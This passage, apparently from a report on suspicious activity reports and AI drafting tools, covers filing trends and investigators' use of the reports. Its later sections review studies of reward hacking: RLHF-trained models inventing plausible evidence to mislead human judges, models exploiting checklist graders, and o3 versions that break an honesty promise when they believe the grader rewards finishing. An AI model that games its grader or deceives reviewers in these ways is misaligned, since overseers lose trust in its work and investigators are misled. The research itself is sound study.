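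Unger and van Waarden traced the difference to legal culture. American regulators relied on harsh sanctions and the courts, while Dutch regulators preferred to teach banks what to report. They doubted that the United States could simply lower its fines, as Takáts had proposed, because its whole legal system relies on deterrence. They also thought that risk-based reporting might not last there, since courts deciding lawsuits could gradually replace the banks' own judgement with precise rules.

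This account of why the two countries differed is plausible, but it is weak evidence that sanctions were the cause. With only two countries, any other difference between them could explain the result, including what they require banks to report. Dutch banks report "unusual" transactions, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *FIU Nederland annual report 2025* (2026), firms must report some transactions simply because they exceed a fixed sum. The Dutch total can therefore change for reasons unrelated to how cautious banks are.

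The Dutch exception doesn't seem to have lasted either. According to FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024*, firms reported almost 3.5 million unusual transactions in 2024, up from just over 2 million the year before. But the number the unit declared suspicious fell from 180,578 to 118,408, or from about 9% of the total to 3%. In March 2026 the Dutch national audit office said it was unclear whether the country's expensive controls worked, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). If a cooperative legal culture had protected the Netherlands from over-reporting, it should have continued to do so unless the culture changed.

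### Better software or worse banks

American filings grew enormously in the years when Takáts was writing. An audit that GAO published in 2009 gives the yearly totals for banks, savings institutions and credit unions:

| Year | SARs filed | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 162,720 | |
| 2001 | 203,528 | +25% |
| 2002 | 273,823 | +35% |
| 2003 | 288,343 | +5% |
| 2004 | 381,671 | +32% |
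| 2005 | 522,655 | +37% |
| 2006 | 567,080 | +8% |
| 2007 | 649,176 | +14% |

The auditors asked regulators, law enforcement agencies and 20 institutions why filings had increased. The most common answers were automated monitoring, which flags far more unusual activity than staff could find by hand, and the penalties against Riggs and AmSouth in 2004 and 2005. The increase only loosely matches the timing of the penalties. Filings grew quickly in those two years, but they had grown about as quickly in 2002, when banks were responding to the attacks of September 2001 and the Patriot Act.

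GAO concluded that nobody could separate the causes, and they probably worked together, since a bank worried by its competitors' penalties has a good reason to buy monitoring software.

Many bankers told GAO that they sometimes filed defensively. Most of them worked at institutions that filed few reports, and some of the heavier filers said they generally didn't file defensively. If both groups were telling the truth, defensive filing can't explain much of the national total, because 31 very large banks filed 44% of the reports from these institutions in 2007. FinCEN and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had each looked for defensive filing and found little evidence of it.

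But Federal Reserve and FinCEN officials disagreed about what makes a SAR defensive. Federal Reserve officials thought a SAR could be defensive if a bank filed it to meet the 30-day deadline before finishing its investigation. FinCEN officials said they wouldn't call a SAR defensive if the bank was unsure about the activity but filed a complete and accurate report. By that standard, being complete and accurate is almost enough to keep a report from counting as defensive. An AI drafter can make almost any report complete, so it could make defensive filing seem to disappear even if banks kept reporting the same activity.

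Economists have also proposed that filings rise because some banks are lax. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues studied money-laundering SARs from American banks by county from 2013 onwards. In their model, a bank short of profit relaxes its reporting, which may attract so many criminals that the bank files more SARs than before, even though it reports a smaller share of the laundering that passes through it.

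The county data fit this account. Banks filed fewer SARs in counties where a few banks dominated deposits and so faced less competition. An increase of one standard deviation in concentration was associated with 11% to 16% fewer SARs. Less profitable banks filed more, though this effect was smaller, at 2% to 4%.

Poor counties might have both struggling banks and more crime, so Gao and colleagues looked for a change in banks' finances unrelated to local crime. They used the shale gas boom, which brought a windfall to banks with branches in the producing areas. In counties outside those areas where the same banks had branches, a windfall one standard deviation larger was associated with about 4% to 9% fewer SARs. The link between weak banks and SARs also held when the researchers controlled for reports from casinos and money transfer firms, which should reflect the amount of local crime.

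Gao and colleagues also tested their explanation against defensive filing. They reasoned that if banks file extra reports to protect themselves from fines, more SARs shouldn't predict more violations. But counties with more SARs later had a larger share of their deposits at banks with money-laundering violations. This is evidence that the extra reports aren't only noise, but it is weaker than Gao and colleagues suggest. A bank that knows it is under investigation may start filing defensively long before regulators announce a penalty, which would produce the same pattern. A bank could also attract criminals and file defensively at the same time.

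The rival explanations differ most on how much laundering banks miss. If better software is responsible for the extra reports, banks are probably missing less than before, but if lax banks are responsible, they are missing more. The number of reports can't show which explanation is right, including for a bank whose filings jump after it installs an AI drafter.

### Firms that file nothing

Over-reporting by some firms doesn't prevent under-reporting by others. AUSTRAC found that 98% of Australian wealth management businesses, such as financial advisers and trustees of investment schemes, filed no SARs in 2025. Three businesses filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's reports. In compliance reports for 2024, 92% of the businesses said they had no high-risk customers.

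A small adviser with a few dozen clients might have nothing to report, and AUSTRAC did not identify any specific missed cases. But AUSTRAC says the sector is exposed to tax evaders hiding assets and fraudsters using stolen identities, so it is hard to believe that nearly every firm went a year without encountering either.

Takáts's model allows for both defensive filing and too little filing, depending on the fine a firm expects, and large and small firms may well expect different fines. American filings between 2004 and 2005 fit this: the largest banks filed 42% more SARs, while banks with assets under $100 million filed 19% fewer. Small credit unions were an exception, filing 79% more. In Italy, inspections had a greater effect on larger banks, which Gara and colleagues suggest may be because larger banks risk more damage to their reputations. A general cut in fines might therefore improve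 reports from large banks but give small firms even less reason to file.

AUSTRAC wrote to the businesses and urged them to improve. It says a similar approach to non-bank lenders produced a "positive uptick" in reports. The increase is encouraging if the lenders had been ignoring real suspicions, but the count alone doesn't show that they had started to look for them. The easiest way to satisfy a regulator that complains about zero reports is to file a few, and AI drafting makes this even easier.

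### Recent fines and filings

Takáts assumed that banks are never fined for reporting too much. In March 2025 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, published a penalty against a payment firm that had regularly sent "unsubstantiated" reports. According to White & Case's *"Unsubstantiated" suspicious transaction reports* (2025), this was the first time BaFin had punished a firm for sending too many unfiltered reports. It had previously punished several for reporting late, which encouraged firms to file whenever they were in doubt.

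In principle, a penalty for bad reports corrects the one-sided incentive in Takáts's model, but BaFin's penalty gave firms little guidance on how many weak reports are too many. BaFin treated the reports as evidence that the firm's monitoring was inadequate but did not disclose its precise reasons, and it still expects firms to report on very slight suspicion.

The penalty had no obvious effect on the national total. Germany's financial intelligence unit received 374,693 SARs in 2025, about 41% more than in 2024, but passed on significantly fewer analyses, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*. This doesn't show that such penalties fail, because one penalty against one payment firm was unlikely to reverse the trend.

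Recent research covers the volume of reports more than the effect of fines. Nazzari's *From (Possible) Detection to Action* (2025) followed Italian reports from 2009 to 2021. Their accuracy appears to have declined as filings rose, according to a passage quoted in RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* (2025). Over those twelve years, Italy therefore looks more like the country that dalla Pellegrina and colleagues described than the inspection study alone would suggest. But the intelligence unit and the police have limited staff, so they will use a smaller share of the reports as filings rise, even if the reports are just as good. Nazzari's finding therefore doesn't establish that banks became more defensive, let alone that fines caused it.

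The United States may soon provide a better test. American regulators collected 61% less in money-laundering and sanctions fines in 2025 than in 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Money Laundering and Sanction Fines Fall 61% Amid US Deregulation* (2025). If fear of fines causes defensive filing, American banks should file fewer or better reports over the next few years, provided they expect the leniency to last. The effect will be hard to measure, though, because FinCEN also changed its guidance on what to file and document in 2025 and 2026, and banks are adopting AI drafters at the same time.

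## What investigators do with the reports they receive

A surplus of weak SARs does little harm if investigators can easily pick out the good ones. American agencies publish many figures on their use of bank reports, but most of these figures show only that someone searched the reports or that a suspect had one on file, not whether the report helped.

### How many reports, and from whom

American firms filed 4.105 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in calendar year 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a higher figure, 4.8 million, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

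Most of the gap probably comes from continuing and amended reports. If the activity continues after a bank's first SAR, the bank can file a continuing SAR covering the next 90 days, and it can amend a report that contains mistakes. According to Butler's *More SARs, not better ones* (2026), the 4.1 million counts only original reports. About 85% of the SARs filed in 2019 were originals, according to FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020). At that rate, 4.1 million originals would mean about 4.8 million SARs in total. The match is only approximate, because the two years overlap by nine months and the 85% is from 2019.

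Banks and credit unions seem to file nearly all the follow-ups. Their count rises from 2.2 million SARs in the smaller total to 2.8 million in the larger one, while the count for all other filers, such as casinos and money transfer firms, rises only from about 1.9 million to about 2.0 million. This makes sense, since a bank that keeps a customer keeps seeing the same deposits. The smaller total better reflects how many new suspicions firms report, and the larger one better reflects how much text arrives in FinCEN's database.

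A small share of firms files most suspicious activity reports (SARs). In 2019, 12,148 institutions filed at least one, but ten of them (six banks and four money services businesses) filed nearly half the total. Under 2% of filers produced 81% of the reports, and more than half filed fewer than ten each. By 2022 the total had risen 59% to 4.37 million, from slightly fewer filers, according to a FinCEN notice (2024). More recent figures on concentration are less complete, but two institutions filed over a quarter of 5,702 reports on health care fraud, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases financial trend analysis on health care fraud* (2026).

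The ten biggest filers of 2019 supplied an average of about 5% of the national total each. If one of them adopts an AI drafter, the change could improve or worsen a noticeable share of the reports American investigators read.

In 2019, 44% of SAR narratives took up no more than half a page, and another 39% took up no more than a page. Even before language models, longer narratives didn't necessarily reflect more thought. FinCEN sampled SARs from two of the largest filers outside banking and found that 94% of the longer narratives were long because they listed transactions, which the filer seemed to have tracked automatically.

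### What agencies mean by "use"

Some investigators read new SARs as they arrive, looking for cases to open. Others search the SAR database for a person or company they are already investigating.

IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax authority's criminal branch, does both. According to the IRS (2026), IRS-CI leads or joins review teams in 94 federal court districts, and these teams meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them to an agency. In an interview with the law firm Adams and Reese (*SAR Quality Over Quantity*, 2026), IRS-CI official Maisha Horton describes downloading thousands of SARs a month in large districts and having to sort them quickly.

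No comparable figure shows how many SARs anyone opens. The nearest is for currency transaction reports, the automatic reports on cash above $10,000. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that agencies had used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. They opened under 3% of those same reports during 2023, even counting access through their internal systems.

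The published figures measure quite different things:

| Figure | What counts as use |
|---|---|
| Under 3% of currency transaction reports | An agency opened the report during 2023 |
| 94% of IRS-CI cases | Someone searched the bank reports |
| 89% of new IRS-CI cases | The main suspect had a report of any kind on file |
| 80% of new IRS-CI cases | The main suspect had a SAR on file |
| 12% of new IRS-CI cases | The case began with a report of any kind |
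| 39% of the FBI's complex financial crime cases | The FBI linked the case to a SAR or currency transaction report |

The low figure for currency transaction reports is weak evidence of how often investigators open SARs. Banks file over 20 million currency transaction reports a year, mostly without suspecting anyone, so investigators probably open SARs more often. The 5.4% also leaves out a lot of activity. In fiscal 2025, agencies ran 63.9 million searches of bank reports, and only 4% went through FinCEN's own search tool.

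The IRS-CI figures look far more impressive, but they count a search even if it finds nothing. A suspect can also have a SAR on file that gave the investigator no new information. As banks file more reports, more suspects will have one by chance, so the 80% figure could rise even if the reports don't improve. IRS-CI also cites a 98% conviction rate in cases with bank reports, but gives no rate for cases without them.

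The share of cases that began with a report comes closest to showing that a report made a difference. Of the 12% of IRS-CI cases that began with a report, about nine in ten began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one case in ten. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the Bank Secrecy Act, notes that the share of cases starting from bank reports has fallen for four years in a row. The fall could mean that the reports are getting worse or that agents are finding more leads elsewhere.

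The FBI's figures vary by type of crime, from 15% of international terrorism cases to 48% in its organised drug crime programme. Across the five programmes that FinCEN lists, the suspects appeared in about 20,000 SARs altogether, or 0.4% of the year's total. The other 99.6% may still have been useful, since hundreds of other agencies search the same database and a SAR may become useful later.

Investigators rate the reports highly. In FinCEN's 2025 survey of about 1,400 users, 91% called the data valuable and 90% said it had helped them find new leads. But FinCEN warns in a footnote that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) puts the response rates for FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 at 2% to 10%. People who use the reports a lot may be more likely to reply. Nearly everyone who searches a database can also find it valuable even if most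 of its contents are worthless.

A law passed in 2021 required the Justice Department to report every year on how often bank reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO found that none of the agencies the department contacted had supplied those statistics, because their systems didn't connect the use of a report to the outcome of a case. The department's first annual report also left out two agencies that do track some uses of the reports, because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests. It has since acted on GAO's recommendations, and its second report contained more statistics.

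A SAR is often only one piece of a large file. FinCEN gives awards for successful prosecutions that used bank reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in the 37 cases nominated in 2025, an average of 437 per case, though award nominees are not typical cases.

### More reports and more convictions

Researchers can test whether countries that receive more reports convict more launderers, even without records that follow each report. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) did this for the European Union in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*. They used Europol's counts of reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016, to allow time for investigations and trials. Five of the 28 countries, including France, had no usable conviction data.

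Their basic model is

convictions = A × reports^β

with both measured per 100,000 people. A stands for how readily a country turns reports into convictions, and β for how strongly convictions respond to more reports. If β is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions. If β is 0.5, doubling the reports adds 41%, and if β is 0 it adds nothing.

The answer depends heavily on what the model holds constant. These are the results for average yearly convictions over the three years after the reports:

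| What the model holds constant | β | Extra convictions if reports double |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.48 | 39% |
| Fixed differences between countries | 0.76 | 69% |
| Those differences and a common trend over time | 0.18 | 13% (could be chance) |
| Those differences and the effect of each year | 0.20 | 15% (could be chance) |

The top row compares countries that may define a reportable transaction quite differently. The next row avoids this problem by comparing each country with itself over time, and the link between reports and convictions is stronger there. In both rows, convictions rise less than proportionally with reports. That pattern fits Takáts's crying-wolf theory, but it would also appear if prosecutors and courts could handle only a limited number of cases.

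But reports and convictions were both rising across Europe. Reports per person grew by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. If politicians demanded action on money laundering, banks might file more reports and prosecutors might bring more cases, even if nobody read the reports. Once the model removes the trend that countries share, it tests whether convictions grew faster in countries where reports grew faster. Jensen and colleagues found no clear sign that they did, and concluded that the original link was probably spurious.

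These results don't rule out a benefit from extra reports. The margin of error on the 0.18 estimate runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, and a β of 0.5 would be a substantial effect. Removing the common trend could also remove part of a real effect, if reports had helped in every country at about the same time. The less-than-proportional pattern is uncertain too, because the largest estimate of β, 0.80, had a margin of error that included 1.

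The study also counts only money laundering convictions, and it gives a minor case the same weight as a huge one. An employee of the Danish financial intelligence unit pointed out to Jensen and colleagues that a report may help convict someone of another crime, such as tax evasion. Leaving out those convictions is a serious omission, because over half of the new IRS-CI cases with a bank report on the main suspect were tax cases, according to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*.

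American totals don't show a simple link between filings and convictions either. SARs rose 59% from 2019 to 2022, while the number of defendants found guilty after being charged under federal money-laundering laws fell from 1,112 to 971, according to GAO. This is weak evidence because the pandemic disrupted the courts in those years. Neither comparison tests whether better reports would produce more convictions.

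### How extra reports can hide good ones

Suppose a review team receives 1,000 SARs, of which 100 matter. It has time to open 200 and picks them at random, so it finds about 20 of the 100.

Now banks send another 1,000 reports, of which 20 are important. The pile contains 120 important reports among 2,000, or 6% instead of 10%. The team still opens 200 but finds only 12 important ones, eight fewer than before, even though banks have reported 20 more. It would have to open about 333 to find 20 again.

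The team finds fewer cases here with the extra reports because only 2% of them matter, compared with 10% of the original reports. If more than 10% of the extra reports had mattered, the team would have found more cases than before.

Real teams don't choose reports at random. Suppose software flags 80% of the important reports and 10% of the rest, and the team opens the flagged ones first. The table shows how many important reports the team finds among the 200 it opens, in this case and two others. All the numbers are invented.

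| How the team chooses | From 1,000 reports | From 2,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 12 |
| Software flags 80% of those that matter, 10% of the rest | 81 | 68 |
| Software flags 80% of those that matter, 40% of the rest | 36 | 23 |
| Perfect sorting | 100 | 120 |

Good sorting greatly reduces the damage from extra reports, and perfect sorting turns them into a benefit. But sorting depends on how the narratives are worded. If an AI drafter uses the same alarming phrases in every case, software that searches for those phrases will flag many more reports that don't matter, as in the third row. In this example, the extra flags do more damage than doubling the number of reports.

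In Calder's case, a narrative about cash deposits below $10,000 would resemble many others, because firms ticked the box for structuring on about 1.25 million SARs in fiscal 2025. The funnel-account narrative would be much easier to distinguish. Horton told Adams and Reese that a clear explanation of the bank's reasoning can determine whether investigators in a busy district notice a SAR.

Agencies that have too few people to read every SAR could use language models to do it. They would still have too few agents to pursue the cases, and a model can't recover facts that the bank left out.

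### The case for keeping reports nobody reads

Defenders of heavy filing have a good reply to the overload argument. Investigators search SARs by name, so a report that nobody opens this year may matter in five years, when its subject comes up in another case. Adding a million reports about other people does little to hide it from an investigator who searches for the right name.

The IRS-CI figures support this. About 80% of its new cases have a SAR on the main suspect, but only about 10% began with one. That gap would be expected if agents mostly find suspects by other means and then look them up, though some of the SARs in cases that began another way may have added nothing. Even a defensive SAR can be useful in such a search, since the bank's reason for filing doesn't affect whether the account numbers are right.

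The reply holds only if someone already has another reason to search. If no victim, informant or other investigation ever points to Calder, only the review teams that read new reports are likely to find the SAR, and they are the ones overload affects.

The report must also contain the terms that a later investigator will search for. If the FBI starts investigating Northgate Handsets, the exporter, in 2029, a search for "Northgate" will find the funnel-account narrative but not the structuring one, which doesn't include that name. Horton says investigators often search the narrative text and advises banks to repeat account numbers and related names there. An AI drafter could do this easily and consistently if an earlier step had found the names.

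The delay must also be harmless. By 2029 the branch video will be gone unless someone asked for it in time, and the money will probably have left Northgate's account. Banks must keep a SAR's supporting records for only five years, so an investigator who finds the SAR after that may have only its narrative.

The narrative's accuracy matters a great deal at that point, because an investigator in 2032 would have no way to check a false statement that the bank had looked for related accounts and found none.

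## Experiments on whether models learn to satisfy their graders

A developer who trains a model to draft reports that reviewers approve wants the reports to be truer, but the model may only learn to make them more convincing. Lang and colleagues proved that this can happen when reviewers see only part of the work, though their theorem doesn't establish how large the problem is. Researchers have tried to measure it on reading, medical and scientific questions and on computer code, where they can look up the right answer or at least consult a better grader.

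### People with a few minutes to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF, the training on human preferences that Lang and colleagues analysed, makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They gave small language models two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

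Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two automated graders, in separate runs. One grader was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies and pick the better one. For programming, they first watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

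People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it on the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result can't be explained by a change in which questions it got wrong.

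| Training reward | Change in approvals | Judges' overall error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grader built for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general grader | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training. The paper describes the rises in false approvals as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong outputs. The judges in the top row had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

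If 20 of a bank's 100 drafts were wrong, reviewers with the false approval rates in the top row would approve 8 of them before the model's training and 13 afterwards. The bank would see only that its approval rate had gone up.

The judges were as diligent after training as before. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on programs written after training. But the outputs had changed. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before, its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, it invented plausible statistics and stopped contradicting itself. After training, the programming model wrote tangled code that the judges struggled to follow, so they relied on their own simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

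Wen and colleagues also trained models by directly rewarding correct outputs. Those models gave more correct outputs, and their mistakes misled people far less often. So flaws in the reward seem to have caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A grader that never saw the passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found from the code that the reading experiment differed greatly from ordinary RLHF. The automated graders received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding right, but they could not tell whether it was right.

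The model didn't see much of the passages either, because the code cut each one off after 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and they averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had another language model check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 89% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. When they repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Training can't teach a model much besides persuasion if the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't recognise it.

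The programming experiment had milder problems. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general grader. They gave the full passage to both the model and the grader, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Training raised both the model's reward and its accuracy, as RLHF is supposed to do. Accuracy rose from about 50% to just over 70%.

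They also withheld the passage again while keeping the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training, so the result didn't meet their definition of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls. This suggests that the original effect was fragile as well as dependent on the missing passage. The definition is rather narrow, though, because it excludes a drafter that wins more approvals without becoming more accurate, which is roughly what Wen and colleagues had reported.

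Wen and colleagues replied that the graders' flaws were intentional. They wanted to imitate real supervisors, who can't check a long article in a few minutes, and they said many companies also shorten texts to save computing power. They added that they had never instructed the model to mislead anyone or rewarded it for doing so.

Chandna and colleagues make the stronger argument about standard practice. The paper they criticize presented its training as a standard method and didn't mention the missing passages, so its figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues still think the underlying risk is plausible.

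The human results still hold, but they support a narrower claim. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests on people, and they didn't rerun the programming task or the reading task with its purpose-built grader. People who had the passage in front of them accepted 65% to 70% of the wrong answers from models trained against a grader that hadn't seen the passage.

That is unlike how a large AI developer trains a model, but it may be close to how a bank drafts and reviews compliance reports. An automated grader that scores a narrative for completeness and coherence without checking it against the case file is in the same position as the graders in the reading task. A drafter that receives only a summary of Calder's alert is like the model that saw a tenth of the passage. The corrected experiment gives some reason to hope that giving both the whole file would help, but it doesn't show how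 much, because the researchers changed several things at once.

### Training a model against a checklist

Banks check the quality of narratives with lists of required items, and AI developers increasingly train models in a similar way. A grader, also a language model, marks each item on a checklist, called a rubric, as met or not met. The model being trained receives a reward equal to the share of items met, weighted by importance. Developers use rubrics for questions that have no single right answer.

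*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score with a simple equation:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is whatever the grader rewards other than quality, such as length, flattery, or claims that the answer is correct. In this account, reward hacking happens when training increases bias without improving true quality.

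Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers usually compare the training grader with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) warns that the stronger grader can also be wrong. If the training grader always scores ten points too high, the two scores will differ by ten points even when the model hasn't learned to exploit the grader. The evidence of reward hacking is a gap that widens during training, which a constant bias can't produce.

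In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment most similar to checking work against a bank's quality checklist. They trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own checklist. A cheap, weak grader marked the answers in some runs, and a stronger, more expensive one marked them in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies later marked the same answers against the same checklists.

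At regular points in training, the researchers picked out the items that the training grader had just begun to mark as met. They counted how many of these the whole panel rejected.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical) | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training (science) | 76% | 92% |
| Newly credited items the panel rejected (medical) | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
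| Newly credited items the panel rejected (science) | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's scores rose sharply while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Although the weak grader agreed with the panel on four items in five, most of the new credits it gave by the end of training were wrong. Larger models trained against this grader on the medical questions showed the same pattern.

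Random changes in a careless grader's decisions could explain part of the rise in rejected credits, but they can't explain why the weak grader's total score kept climbing after the panel's had stopped. Some of these changes look like new credits. Once a model stops improving, they make up a growing share of the new credits, even if the model hasn't learned to exploit anything.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test of medical questions with criteria written by doctors, support the panel's. The model trained with the weak grader did best after 200 steps of training, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept improving to the end. Training with the weak checklist grader was still better than no training by this measure.

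Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

- The item asked for several things, and the answer supplied only some of them (36%).
- The answer never stated the required point or left out the reason for it, and the grader filled in the gap (35%).
- The answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point (29%).

A grader could wrongly credit the structuring narrative about Calder in each of these ways. An item requiring the date and amount of each deposit might pass because the narrative gives a period and a total. An item on why the activity is unusual for this customer might pass because the narrative includes the phrase "inconsistent with the customer's stated business", though it omits the contractors' cheques that Calder had promised. An item on where the money went might pass because the narrative includes outgoing wires, though it doesn't name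 Northgate.

The strong grader gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weak one, but the mix of error types was almost the same. A bank that pays for a better automated grader should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but of the same kinds. It could also split compound items into separate ones, which would prevent some mistakes of the first kind.

### Answers that vouch for themselves

The structuring narrative also includes the claim that the bank conducted "a thorough review". That phrase gives an investigator no useful information, but an automated grader might well reward it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined responses that included claims to be correct, written by a model trained against a checklist. A language model graded them again, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every required point it marked as met. The average score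 fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

The new instructions may have caused some of that fall by making the grader stricter about everything. Still, a score that halves when the grader has to cite its evidence wasn't measuring much before. The same instruction would be easy to add for a SAR, but quoting from the narrative isn't enough. A grader could quote "A review of related accounts found no connections," and only the case file would show whether anyone did the review.

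High scores can also stop being informative. At one stage of training, all eight of the model's attempts received full marks on 41% of questions, so the checklist scores could not separate better attempts from worse ones on those questions. A bank has the same problem when nearly all its drafts pass quality control, because the pass rate gives almost no indication of which drafts would help an investigator.

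### What the checklist leaves out

Even a perfect grader can only check what is on its checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a language model wrote a checklist that tested only whether the answer named the right capital city. An answer that did so but contained a separate factual error got full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They compared a model's answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. Judges who used the checklist preferred the answers from after training, but judges who assessed the answers as a whole, without a checklist, preferred those from before.

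The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, and they contained more factual errors and irrelevant material. Many checklist items reward an answer for mentioning something, so the model learned to mention more things, and each extra claim could be wrong. The link between these items and lower quality is only a correlation, and judges without a checklist may have their own preferences, such as for short answers. HealthBench can't resolve this because it also uses a checklist.

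This is probably the most worrying result for SARs, because the stronger grader wasn't making many mistakes. FFIEC's six questions mostly cover what a narrative should contain, and a narrative loses no marks for putting the useful fact late. A drafter trained on them could write steadily longer narratives that answered every question but took investigators more time to read. Adding items for concision and accuracy might help, but a grader can't check accuracy without the case file.

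### Models that track the grader

A model trained on approval can learn habits, such as writing long answers, without representing the grader. It can also learn to predict what its grader will approve and produce that. As long as the grader rewards good work, a model that has learned to please its grader will behave the same as one that has learned to do the job well, so the two are hard to tell apart.

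Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its beliefs about its grader over its beliefs about its developer. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction that the grader supposedly rewards, the model is putting its beliefs about the grader first.

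The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
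|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest if it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In the bank example, it would draft reports reliably only if the reviewer checked the file.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions leaned more towards the grader's supposed preference. When the conflict in the documents was between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the results changed much less over the run. The later versions were therefore probably not just more obedient to whatever they had read.

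The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then tested a model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

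The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no effect when it tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The replication was a training-course project, so it deserves less weight than the original. But the original covers a single training run at one company, mostly on coding, and the released o3 may behave differently from versions without safety training.

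*Physics of RL*, a post presenting a toy mathematical model, suggests that whether a model learns to satisfy its grader depends on how varied its training is. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 kinds of task. A trick that works for only one kind earns a reward in 1% of the training, but the strategy of working out what the grader scores highly earns one nearly everywhere. That strategy can therefore become dominant even if the model rarely uses it at first. In the toy model, the rarer the strategy is at the start, the more varied the training must be for this to happen.

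Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general mathematical framework describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several training pipelines.

If the toy model is right about variety, a vendor that trains a drafter only on SAR approvals will probably get fixed habits, such as stock phrases and long lists of transactions. A tendency to track the grader would more likely come from the general-purpose model the vendor started with, which had already been trained on a huge variety of tasks. This matters for testing because a drafter that tracks its grader might write better narratives for an audit it recognises than for routine alerts, whereas stock phrases will appear whoever the reader is.

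### Copying work that a check has accepted

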